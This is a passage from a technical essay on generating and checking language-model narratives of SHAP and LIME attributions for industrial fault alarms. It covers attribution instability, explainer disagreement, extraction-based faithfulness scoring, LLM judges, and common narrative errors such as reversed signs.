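> The risk score is 10 points above average, and sensor A accounts for all of the difference. Sensor B has no effect on the score.

From the second record, it could write this.

> The risk score is 10 points above average. Sensors A and B contribute equally, with 5 points each.

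Both narratives are faithful to their records. A technician who wants to know what happens if sensor B fails needs the first narrative, because the score wouldn't change. But someone looking for the source of the heat could take that narrative to mean that B's reading is unremarkable, when it is just as high as A's.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a similar example to argue for the interventional version, because it is wrong to credit an input that the model doesn't use. The paper argues that the interventional calculation, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation, is the right definition.

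The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on impossible inputs, such as $b=1$ with values of $a$ that never occur alongside it. This is harmless in a linear formula, but a neural network may produce almost any output on such out-of-distribution inputs. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025), which uses data from a chip plant, makes the same objection to standard Shapley values, which it says rely on unrealistic routes through the production process. Conditional values avoid impossible inputs but require a further model of how the features are related, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out.

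*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. When the researchers reset loan applicants' top-ranked features to average values, the model's estimate of default fell faster with interventional rankings. Conditional rankings found more of the genes behind a simulated drug response. The explanation of an alarm should describe the model, so interventional values are usually the better choice for an evidence record, as long as the impossible inputs don't distort them much. The record also has to name the version used, because the language model can't identify it from the numbers.

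### Retraining the model

The formulas $10a$, $10b$ and $5a+5b$ give the same score whenever the two sensors agree, so they fit the training data equally well. Random details of training may determine which one the plant gets. The formulas' interventional attributions are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), respectively. If the plant retrains its model every month, the narrative for identical readings may correctly attribute the score to sensor A in March and to sensor B in April, because the model itself has changed.

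*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that no explainer can avoid this. When two features are interchangeable, equally good models will rank them in opposite orders, so a ranking that accurately describes each model must change with retraining. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong for some of the models or rank the features as tied, as conditional SHAP does by giving (5, 5) for all three formulas. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

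The best test on industrial sensor data is *Do RUL explanations hold up?* by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). They trained neural networks to predict how many cycles a jet engine has left, using NASA's simulated C-MAPSS data, and ranked the importance of every sensor at every time step. Adding 5% noise to the readings left the rankings almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Retraining the same network from a different random start changed them much more, which a test that only added noise would have missed. The correlation was 0.63 for integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input between a baseline and the actual reading, and 0.56 for occlusion, a form of ablation. These figures come from only two training runs, and a narrative's choice of sensors may be more stable than they suggest, since a narrative wouldn't rank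 hundreds of combinations of sensor and time step.

Stability does not prove fidelity either. Nguyen and colleagues also tested attention weights, which indicate how strongly a Transformer network draws on each time step. The weights were just as stable under noise, but blanking out the top 20% of entries changed the predicted life by only 13 cycles, compared with about 35 for the other two methods.

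Explanations are more stable for bearing data. *CS-SHAP* (2025) explains the same fault with three types of network and gets broadly similar explanations, although the one for the weakest classifier gives almost no weight to one of the fault's two components in the signal.

### When explainers disagree

Different explanation methods can also produce different explanations of the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreement. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare attribution values, which mean different things in different methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, so Krishna and colleagues based their measures of disagreement on these.

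Suppose LIME gives the pump's temperature +0.28, vibration +0.22, lubrication +0.06 and load +0.04. SHAP ranks vibration first, then temperature, load and lubrication, and gives lubrication a negative sign. The first three measures below use the top three features.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | Share of top features that both lists contain | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share of top features in the same position in both | 0 |
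| Sign agreement | Share of top features in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Order of all features, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.6 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 4/6 |

The rank correlation is Spearman's, which for $n$ features is $1-6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Here every feature moves by one place, so the result is $1-24/60=0.6$. None of the five figures reflects the change in lubrication's sign, because lubrication is outside SHAP's top three. Analysts can use the same measures to compare two runs of one explainer.

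Krishna and colleagues found a great deal of disagreement between explainers. On a neural network trained on criminal-justice records, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation for some cases. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when they scored large patches of images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In 86% of responses to a question about how they would resolve a disagreement, practitioners relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know what to do.

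Explainers seem to agree more often on a simulated chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman Process. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) found that SHAP and integrated gradients picked out the same variables for most faults. One exception was a random variation in the composition of a feed. The neural network recognized this fault with 99% accuracy, but SHAP picked out the compressor's power and the separator's cooling water, while integrated gradients picked out the reactor's cooling water. Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative here because the variables it picked out strayed further from normal. However, how far a variable strayed doesn't establish whether the network relied on it. Hiding each set of variables from the network in turn would have tested this more directly.

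### An attribution is not a physical cause

The actual cause was the composition of the feed, which neither explainer could identify because it was not among the model's inputs. The plant measures how much of that feed flows in but not what it contains. The explainers could only identify symptoms elsewhere in the plant.

Even when the cause of a failure is among the inputs, its attribution describes only that input's effect on the program's output. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real object from the numbers fed into the program. Changing the numbers changes the output, but this doesn't show that changing the object would prevent the failure. For example, cooling the pump's temperature probe with a fan would lower the estimate without helping the bearing. The lubrication interval is a more dangerous example, because an engineer who mistook its negative attribution for a physical effect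 would conclude that the plant should grease its pumps less often.

Attributions can therefore help decide what to inspect, but not what to change. It is reasonable to recommend inspecting the bearing because vibration is the main reason for the alarm. Recommending that the bearing be cooled to prevent the failure would need support from an engineer or a physical model of the pump. The counterfactual with the load at 60% is not a safer guide, because it kept the temperature at 84 °C even though a lighter load would probably cool the bearing.

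*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for causal links between features and separates each feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect. If the load heats the bearing, the load's value also includes the effect of that heating on the prediction. The values still explain the prediction, and someone has to supply the knowledge of which features influence which.

dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, tried to get it from data. They used SHAP to select the most influential variables in the Tennessee Eastman Process, as few as 10 of 52, and ran five algorithms that infer causal links. They report that the resulting diagrams match SHAP's findings strikingly well. Some of that match was inevitable, because the diagrams could contain only variables that SHAP had selected.

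*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) considers only changes that the process could produce. On 22 datasets from real event logs, its explanations were generally shorter and more stable than those from LIME and SHAP. The method explains predictions about sequences of events, so a plant couldn't apply it directly to a vibration reading.

### What can engineers fix before the text is written?

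If the prediction model consists of decision trees, TreeSHAP can compute the attributions without sampling combinations. Its path-dependent version fills in unknown features using information stored in the trees. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function but get different feature rankings from this version. The interventional version doesn't have this fault, but it still depends on the background data. Neither version solves the problem of retraining.

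Ablation needs no sampling either, which suits safety-critical applications, where Chen and colleagues note a preference for deterministic outputs. However, it can miss the effect of sensors that back each other up. Suppose the risk score is ten times the higher of two temperature readings, $a$ and $b$. Both are currently 1, the highest value either sensor ever gives. If an engineer replaces $a$ with its average of 0, the score stays at 10 because $b$ is still 1, and replacing only $b$ has the same result. Ablation therefore gives (0, 0), whereas interventional SHAP gives (5, 5). A language model that faithfully described the ablation values would report that neither sensor affected the score.

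Fixing the background data and the random seed makes every run identical, which is useful for audits but only repeats one random draw. Summarizing the background data as a few cluster averages can be worse. When Hwang and colleagues did this, the runs agreed much more with one another but often disagreed with the result for the full data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the researchers' reference level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples. Repeating the calculation with new draws is a better remedy. Patel's KernelSHAP explanations took about 2.5 seconds each, so a plant with a similar model could run 20 for one alarm in under a minute.

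Grouping works well for redundant sensors. If an engineer treats $a$ and $b$ as a single feature called "bearing temperature", that feature gets all 10 points under both versions of SHAP and for all three formulas. The narrative no longer shows which sensor the model uses, but a maintenance technician rarely needs to know. Grouping suits load and temperature less well, because the operator can change the load, and a combined figure would hide how much the load matters.

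Caraker and colleagues average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, so that the rankings reverse less than 1% of the time. The average describes the whole set, but a plant usually runs one model. If that model is $10a$, (5, 5) is the wrong explanation for it. The plant could avoid this problem by averaging the models' predictions as well. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the prediction model so that explainers agree more, but two explainers can agree and both be wrong.

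Engineers can report any remaining uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that the report accompanying a work order include the model's accuracy, a test of what happens when the top inputs are blanked out, and the agreement between training runs. An evidence record could also name the background data and give the spread over repeated runs. For the pump, the record might look like this.

| Feature | Average over 20 SHAP runs | Range | LIME's sign |
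|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | +0.30 | +0.26 to +0.34 | + |
| Bearing temperature | +0.15 | +0.10 to +0.20 | + |
| Load | +0.12 | +0.08 to +0.17 | + |
| Hours since lubrication | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 | + |

A narrative of this record could be more careful without being much longer.

> Vibration is the main reason for the high estimate. Bearing temperature and load also raise it, by similar amounts. The time since the last lubrication raises it according to one explanation method and lowers it according to the other.

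The operator may not need to see the ranges, but the language model's input must include them. Without them, nothing in the input would indicate that the model should not rank temperature above load.

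## How is agreement between text and explanation measured?

An engineer with the pump's evidence record can check one narrative in a minute or two. A plant that generates hundreds of narratives a day needs a program to check them, but programs can't compare a table with a paragraph as they easily compare two tables. Another language model, called the extraction model, therefore usually turns the paragraph back into a table first. This method catches most outright errors but is less reliable when the wording is vague. Papers also count agreement differently, so a score of 95% in one may be no better than 90% in another.

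### Turning the narrative back into a table

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed the version of this method that later studies have adopted. They explained predictions about football awards, credit risk and students' exam results. Their language models received a table of the four features with the largest SHAP values and wrote about ten sentences. The text had to make clear the direction and importance of each feature's effect and suggest a possible reason for it.

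The extraction model then received the narrative, a description of the prediction task and a list of all the prediction model's features. It didn't receive the attributions, because it could have copied them instead of relying on the text. For every feature in the narrative, it returned the rank, the sign, the value and the assumption, which is the general claim the narrative uses to justify the effect. For the pump, an assumption might be "strong vibration indicates a worn bearing". The extraction model could leave the value or the assumption blank, but not the rank or the sign, so it would have to guess the sign from a sentence such as "the lubrication interval also played a part".

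Finally, an ordinary program compared the ranks, signs and values with the original table. This step uses no language model, so it gives the same result every time. The assumptions needed a separate test because the table contains nothing to compare them with.

### Scoring a flawed narrative

Suppose a narrating model wrote this about the pump.

> The bearing has an estimated 62% probability of failing within seven days, mainly because its vibration, at 7.1 mm/s, is far above average. The next most important reasons are, in order, the heavy load on the pump, the bearing temperature of 88 °C and the 2,900 hours since the last lubrication.

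The extraction model would return the entries in the "text" columns below.

| Feature | Rank: text | Rank: record | Sign: text | Sign: record | Value: text | Value: record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 1 | 1 | + | + | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Load | 2 | 3 | + | + | none | 92 |
| Bearing temperature | 3 | 2 | + | + | 88 | 84 |
| Hours since lubrication | 4 | 4 | + | − | 2,900 | 2,900 |

Let $n$ be the number of features in the narrative, $s_j$ and $r_j$ the extracted sign and rank of feature $j$, and $s_j^*$ and $r_j^*$ the correct ones from the record. Sign accuracy and rank accuracy are the shares that match:

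$$\text{SA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[s_j=s_j^*]=\frac34,\qquad \text{RA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[r_j=r_j^*]=\frac24.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Value accuracy requires a decision about the load, because the narrative calls it heavy without giving a number. If $m$ is the number of values in the text and $c$ the number of correct ones, the two options are

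$$\text{VA}_{\text{stated}}=\frac{c}{m}=\frac23,\qquad \text{VA}_{\text{all}}=\frac{c+(n-m)}{n}=\frac{2+1}{4}=\frac34.$$

The first leaves omissions out and the second counts them as correct.

These scores don't reflect how much an error matters. Rank accuracy is the lowest, at 2/4, because a single swap puts two features in the wrong place. The swapped features, temperature and load, had overlapping ranges in the 20 SHAP runs of the earlier example, so their order was uncertain anyway. Comparing features in pairs is fairer. The narrative has five of the six pairs in the right order, and all five if the uncertain pair is left out. The wrong sign for lubrication lowers the scores less, but it directly contradicts the explainer.

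The scores also don't count some invented features, because Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave out any extracted feature that the prediction model doesn't have. If the narrative had also listed corrosion, which isn't in the pump's record, as a cause, its accuracies would not have changed.

Averages can also make a set of narratives look better than it is. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* reports errors in 31 of its 100 initial narratives, although their average rank, sign and value accuracies were 0.900, 0.958 and 0.990. A maintenance manager would probably find the number of narratives with errors more useful than the averages, because a technician acts on one narrative at a time.

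### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues exclude omitted values from the score because they don't want to encourage models to fill the text with numbers. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* counts omitted values as correct. This choice can change which system scores higher.

For example, two systems each write ten narratives about four features, so each could state 40 values. System A states all 40 and gets 36 right. System B states only 20 and gets 17 right. If omissions don't count, A scores 90% and B scores 85%. If omissions count as correct, A still scores 90%, but B scores 92.5%.

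A narrative can get full marks under the first rule by stating a single easy number, and under the second by stating no numbers at all. Reporting the share of values that the text includes, alongside the share that is correct, would solve this problem.

Van den Bulck and colleagues also exclude omissions, but their value accuracy includes any protected attribute that the narrative mentions. None of their prediction models used these attributes, so a wrong age can lower a narrative's score under their measure but not under the 2024 method, which ignores anything that isn't an input of the prediction model. Their narrating models also received each person's full profile, so they could misstate many more values than models given only four features.

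Rank accuracy also depends on how many features the text must cover. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, initial rank accuracy fell from 0.905 with four features to 0.750 with eight, although the same language model wrote both sets of narratives. Sign and value accuracy barely changed. A longer ranking can go wrong in more ways, so the rank scores of Van den Bulck and colleagues, who use three features, are easier to achieve.

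The extraction model can change the result even when the narratives and formulas are identical. The same 100 narratives had an average rank accuracy of 0.863 when Llama 3.3 70B did the extraction and 0.911 when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did it. A reader who saw these figures in separate papers would probably conclude that one narrating model was better than the other.

### How far can the extraction model be trusted?

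An extraction model can miss an error or report one that isn't there. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested for both problems with GPT-4o. They created 60 faulty narratives by shuffling the SHAP values among the features before passing the table to the narrating model. They then compared the text with the original table, and the method flagged all 60. They also tested 60 narratives that members of their team had written. The method flagged eight, but seven of these did contain mistakes or wording too ambiguous to score, leaving one false alarm among 53 sound narratives.

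Catching all 60 faulty narratives is only limited evidence that the method rarely misses errors. Shuffling four attributions usually creates several errors, and the method had to find only one of them to flag the narrative. A single reversed sign in otherwise correct text is much easier to miss. The sample is also small. If the extraction model missed 5% of faulty narratives, it would still catch all 60 about one time in twenty ($0.95^{60}\approx0.046$).

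Later work relies quite heavily on this test. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* cites it as a reason not to look for missed errors, which would have required reading many unflagged narratives. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite it too, but they also checked 100 random extractions by hand. This is better evidence because the narratives were ordinary ones, in which any errors had occurred naturally. Ninety-four extractions were fully correct. The six mistakes involved three values, one sign, one choice of the top three features and one missed probability. The researchers chose an extraction model from a company that supplied none of the narrating models, since language models tend to favor text from their own family.

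A more demanding test would start with correct narratives, change exactly one claim in each, and count how many changes the extraction model finds. This would take little effort, and a plant could run the test on its own kind of text.

False alarms mostly come from vague language. One football narrative listed its features in the right order but called the second effect "slightly" helpful and the third a "minor" boost, so readers couldn't tell which was larger. Another also had the right order but introduced the last feature with "most critically", so the extraction model ranked it second. The researchers reasonably attributed that error to the narrative's wording.

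They also had five extraction models vote, which reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them. In 18 remaining failures, two of the five models were right in ten cases, one was right in four, and none was right in the other four. Voting can't add information that a sentence lacks, so it helped more to have the narrating model replace the vague adverbs with phrases such as "the second most impactful factor", which are also clearer for a human reader.

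### Why perplexity failed

A narrative may state every rank, sign and value correctly and still justify them with nonsense. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues hoped to detect this with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds a text. If the model gives the $N$ words or word parts of a sentence the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, each based on the words before it, then

$$\text{PPL}=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Bigr)^{-1/N}.$$

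A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy", so the idea seemed promising.

Perplexity worked at first as a measure of how reasonable an assumption was. When the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions from narratives by hand to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for all but five.

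They then tried the perplexity measure on complete narratives. They reversed the order and the signs of the attributions before passing them to the narrating models, which had to explain, for instance, why scoring goals had hurt a team's chances. This should have made the assumptions stranger and raised their perplexity. Instead, perplexity fell in every run for Llama 3 and Mistral Large, and it rose in some runs and fell in others for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

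The likely reason is that a good writer can make almost any claim sound natural. When the researchers changed the sentences by hand, they often just negated them, whereas the narrating models wrote smoother justifications. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* tried the same approach in a pilot, found only negligible differences, and dropped it.

Perplexity would be a misleading measure of faithfulness because it gives better scores to predictable text, even when that text is wrong. "The long interval since lubrication lowers the estimate" matches the pump's record, but it would score worse than the more predictable "Overdue lubrication raises the risk of failure."

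The extraction method also detected that the narrating models followed the reversed tables less closely than the genuine ones. With genuine tables, all four models had sign accuracies of at least 0.96, about as good as the researchers' own writing. At similar accuracy with the reversed tables, about 4% of the signs would have matched the original SHAP values, but 15 to 31% did, so the models had often changed an odd sign back to the expected one.

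Comparing the text with a human-written version didn't work much better than perplexity. A common technique turns each text into a list of numbers, treats the lists as vectors, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, with 1 meaning the same direction. Genuine narratives scored about 0.93 against the human versions. Reversing the order and signs of the attributions lowered the score by about 0.01 at most, because the narratives still mentioned the same features in much the same words.

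### Scripts and coverage

The simplest method is a script that checks whether every number in the narrative appears in the record. It would catch the 88 °C in the flawed pump narrative. It would miss the wrong sign, which involves no number, and would accept "a load of 84%" because 84 is in the record as a temperature. It can also raise false alarms, such as when the narrative rounds 7.1 mm/s to "about 7". Scripts are still worth running on every narrative because they take almost no compute and their mistakes are predictable.

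Another kind of check asks whether the narrative covers what mattered. Coverage of SHAP mass is the share of the total size of the attributions, ignoring signs, that belongs to features in the text:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{mentioned}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}.$$

A pump narrative that mentioned only vibration and temperature would cover (0.30 + 0.15)/(0.30 + 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.05), or 73%. This measure is more informative than counting features, because leaving out vibration is worse than leaving out lubrication. But the flawed narrative above would score 100%, because it mentions all four features.

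Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, used both this measure and a stricter one. Their system explains predictions of which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The narratives covered 94% of the SHAP mass, but only about 72% of the required items had the right name, value and direction. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rather than from errors by the narrating model, because the researchers compared each narrative with freshly sampled SHAP values instead of the ones in its prompt.

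### Letting a language model grade the text

A language model can also grade the narrative directly, without the extraction step. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which GPT-4o writes narratives and a separate GPT-4o prompt grades them. The grader receives the SHAP explanation and the narrative, then scores accuracy as 0 or 1, completeness from 0 to 2, and fluency up to 4. Fluency here means similarity to a few sample texts written by the user. A formula based on word count grades conciseness.

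With an early version of the prompt, the grader regularly missed a wrong direction if the values were right, as in the lubrication error. The researchers had to add an explicit instruction to check for wrong directions. With the final version, the grader agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 test narratives and caught 15 of the 16 inaccurate ones. However, the researchers had used the same 50 narratives to improve the prompt, so the grader will likely do worse on new text.

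In the main experiment, sample texts improved the style and apparently harmed correctness. All scores below are on a scale of 0 to 4.

| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Five written by people | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| One written by a person, three by the system | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

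An accuracy of 3.11 means the grader accepted about 78% of the narratives. The samples in the last row did better partly because each machine-written sample had to get full marks for accuracy and completeness before the researchers used it.

Some of the lost accuracy may be due to grading errors. In the two best setups, the grader gave every narrative in one set about malicious PDF files a zero for accuracy. The samples for that set used words like "larger", but the grader had no averages to compare the files with. It also rejected a correct sentence about a mushroom's odor and gills, and the researchers could only guess why. The trade-off between style and correctness is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

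Because the four grades are added together, a narrative with a false statement could still get 12 of the 16 points if it was complete, fluent and short. That is more than the 11.3 averaged by the narratives written without samples, all of which the grader considered accurate. Zytek and colleagues suggest rejecting narratives with low scores and showing the usual chart instead. For a factory, it would be safer to reject any narrative that fails on accuracy, whatever its total.

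A judge's ratings of faithfulness can also be a poor measure of it. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate the direct output of SHAP, LIME and other explainers, not narratives. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with those of 48 people. But its faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the results of a test that removes the supposedly most important features and measures how much the prediction changes. This isn't surprising, because the judge had no way to run the prediction model. People who rated the same charts would have had the same limitation, so their agreement with the judge doesn't make its faithfulness ratings more reliable.

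A judge with the evidence record has an easier task, since the prompt contains everything needed to check the text, but its grades can still be odd. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, the judge gave the narratives 0.76 for faithfulness and a plain-text list of the SHAP values 0.75, even though such a list can hardly misrepresent the values. The researchers note that fresh sampling of the SHAP values may have affected the list's score. I trust an extraction more than a single grade, because an engineer can see which claim failed and look it up. Judges are better suited to scoring qualities with no correct answer in the record, such as how well a text reads, as methods like G-Eval do.

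Researchers still test all of these methods against human annotation, but people are slow and make mistakes too. Seven narratives from Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' own team were faulty or ambiguous. Writing and grading a narrative with Explingo cost less than half a cent. Van den Bulck and colleagues compromised sensibly by using the extraction model for most of the work, then checking by hand that extraction errors had not caused any of the differences they reported as significant.

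### Would a second narrative agree with the first?

Measuring run-to-run consistency requires comparing several narratives of the same record with one another. In a hypothetical set of 30 narratives about the pump, all mention the same four features, but the lubrication interval lowers the estimate in 27 and raises it in the other three. The sign is correct in 90% of the narratives, and 354 of the 435 possible pairs of narratives (81%) agree on it.

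Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They generated 30 narratives while keeping the SHAP values, the patient's data and the retrieved medical evidence fixed, and recorded which features each narrative mentioned. For two narratives that mention the sets of features $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}},$$

where the bars mean the number of features in a set. If one pump narrative mentioned all four features and another left out lubrication, the result would be $3/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.87. The average over all pairs of the clinical narratives was 1.000. Repeated SHAP calculations, which the researchers compared by their full lists of attributions, scored 0.971.

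The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because a Python program had already listed the main features in the prompt, with their values and effects, so the narrating model had little room to choose others. The measure also checks only whether the text mentions each feature, so "receiving dobutamine" and "not receiving dobutamine" count the same. When the researchers tried a smaller language model, some narratives made this kind of error, wrongly stating that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart. The 30 pump narratives would also score 1.000 on this measure, despite the three wrong signs. A factory would need to run its own test on its own records, comparing signs and values as well as mentions.

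Repeated runs on a fixed input, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues used, are also the easiest case. Operators may phrase the same question differently, for example "Why is this pump in alarm?" or "What is behind the 62%?" The wording of the answers can differ, but the signs and values should not. Testing this requires several phrasings of each question.

Versions for different readers are supposed to differ. If the operator's version covers vibration and load and the engineer's covers all four features, a measure based on mentions would count that as inconsistent. It makes more sense to check for contradictions among the features that both versions include, and to report separately what each leaves out. Judges also need a fixed role, because the role can affect their ratings. In Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues' experiment, the role assigned to the judge, from software developer to end user,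 accounted for about 71% of the variation in its ratings for simplicity, but only 7% for faithfulness. If the judge's role changes between reports, a rise in simplicity ratings doesn't show that the explanations became simpler.

In a dialogue, an answer can also conflict with an earlier one. Suppose the first answer correctly describes the effect of lubrication, the engineer replies that a late greasing must surely make things worse, and the language model's next answer agrees. A test of the first answer alone would miss this conflict. The extraction model would have to process every answer, and the program would have to compare each one with the record and with earlier answers.

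### Why temperature zero doesn't settle it

Many studies set the language model's temperature to zero to make its output repeatable. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice of each token is. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, and when $T$ is set to exactly zero, software always chooses that token. In theory, the same prompt should then always produce the same text.

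In practice, the scores themselves can vary slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server usually processes requests from many users together, and the order in which its chips add numbers can depend on how many requests there are. If "raises" and "increases" have almost the same score, this tiny difference can change which one scores higher. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two texts may continue differently. Most such changes are harmless synonyms, but a near tie between "raises" and "lowers" is also possible. The scores can also change if a provider updates the model without changing its name.

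Scores can vary enough between runs to affect comparisons between models. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues repeated their experiment four times at temperature zero. Rank accuracy ranged from 0.904 to 0.975 for GPT-4o and from 0.879 to 0.908 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so comparing GPT-4o's worst run with Claude's best would have put Claude slightly ahead. In that experiment, both the writing of the narratives and the extraction of information from them could vary. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* isolates the extraction by repeating it on unchanged narratives, again at temperature zero. Rank accuracy was 0.905 all five times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but varied between 0.847 and 0.875 with Llama 3.3 70B.

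A plant that runs its own language model can remove most of this variation by fixing the software, the hardware and the number of requests processed together. Otherwise, the simplest way to make sure the operator and the engineer see the same explanation is to generate it once and store it with the alarm.

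## Why do language models misstate explanations, and what corrects them?

If a plant stores one narrative with each alarm, everyone reads the same text, including its mistakes. Many of these mistakes lean toward what a knowledgeable reader would expect. Checking the text against the evidence record and sending the errors back for correction removes most of them. Asking a second language model to improve the prose tends to add new ones.

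### Five kinds of error

A narrative can misstate the pump's evidence record in at least five ways.

| Error | What the record contains | Faulty sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | Lubrication interval lowers the estimate | "The overdue lubrication adds to the risk." |
| Wrong order | Temperature has a larger effect than load | "After vibration, the heavy load matters most." |
| Invented value | Temperature is 84 °C | "The bearing has reached 88 °C." |
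| Unsupported cause | No reason for the vibration | "A cracked outer ring is causing the vibration." |
| Misleading emphasis | Lubrication has the smallest effect | "Most importantly, the lubrication interval lowers the estimate." |

Extracting the claims in an explanation and checking them with a script can catch wrong signs, ranks and values, but not invented causes. Emphasis depends on how a reader interprets a phrase.

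Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain the same 400 unfavorable decisions about loan applicants, employees, students and law-school applicants. The models differed most on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction (its sign).

| Narrating model | Released | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
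| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 2025 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 2025 | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative attributed the decision against the person to a feature that had counted in their favor. Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini did this with more than half of all favorable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 3%.

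Some of these errors came from the model's general expectations. One to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favor, but GPT-4o mini said it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases because it associated longer experience with commitment.

Other misstatements arose because the model had to justify a decision that none of the listed features supported. In a third of the student cases, all three features in the prompt pointed toward passing, yet the student still had to take remedial classes. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large then presented strengths as risks, for instance by mentioning past "challenges" to students who had never failed a class.

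The same could happen at a cautious plant that set its alarm threshold at 0.08. A pump with an estimate of 0.09 would trigger the alarm even though the average estimate is 0.10, and all of its attributions could be negative. The correct explanation is that the threshold is below the average. The prompts for the student narratives did include the threshold, which was 10%, so some models need more than the threshold to get the explanation right.

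In 82% of rank errors, the right three features appeared in the wrong order. GPT-4o mini, for example, always ranked the checking account first in credit narratives, whatever its attribution. It also changed some values. It described employees with outside job offers as having few, the most common answer among successful employees, and then used this as a reason for denying them a promotion.

A language model can also attach a correct number to the wrong quantity. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) describes a monitoring system for tank levels and vessel temperatures. Conventional programs called detectors decide whether an unusual reading comes from the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data, and a language model puts the decision into words. Two explanations by Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, misreported the 40 seconds the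 detectors needed to decide as the time a sensor had been stuck. Three others described growing noise in a signal as a bias, meaning a constant offset. A technician who believed this might recalibrate the instrument, which wouldn't remove the noise.

An explanation can mislead through emphasis without containing a false sentence. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrative about stroke risk that listed all the top features under a heading for the reasons behind a positive prediction. Two of them, hypertension and gender, had lowered the risk estimate, but the heading made them appear to have raised it.

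### Why surprising findings suffer most

Suppose a plant's narratives include 1,000 signs, and an engineer would correctly guess 950 of them. Model A always writes the expected sign, and Model B gets a random 5% wrong, so both have a sign accuracy of 95%. But Model A gets all 50 unexpected signs wrong, while Model B misses only two or three of them. Sign accuracy is therefore much more informative if the plant reports it separately for features whose effect is unexpected.

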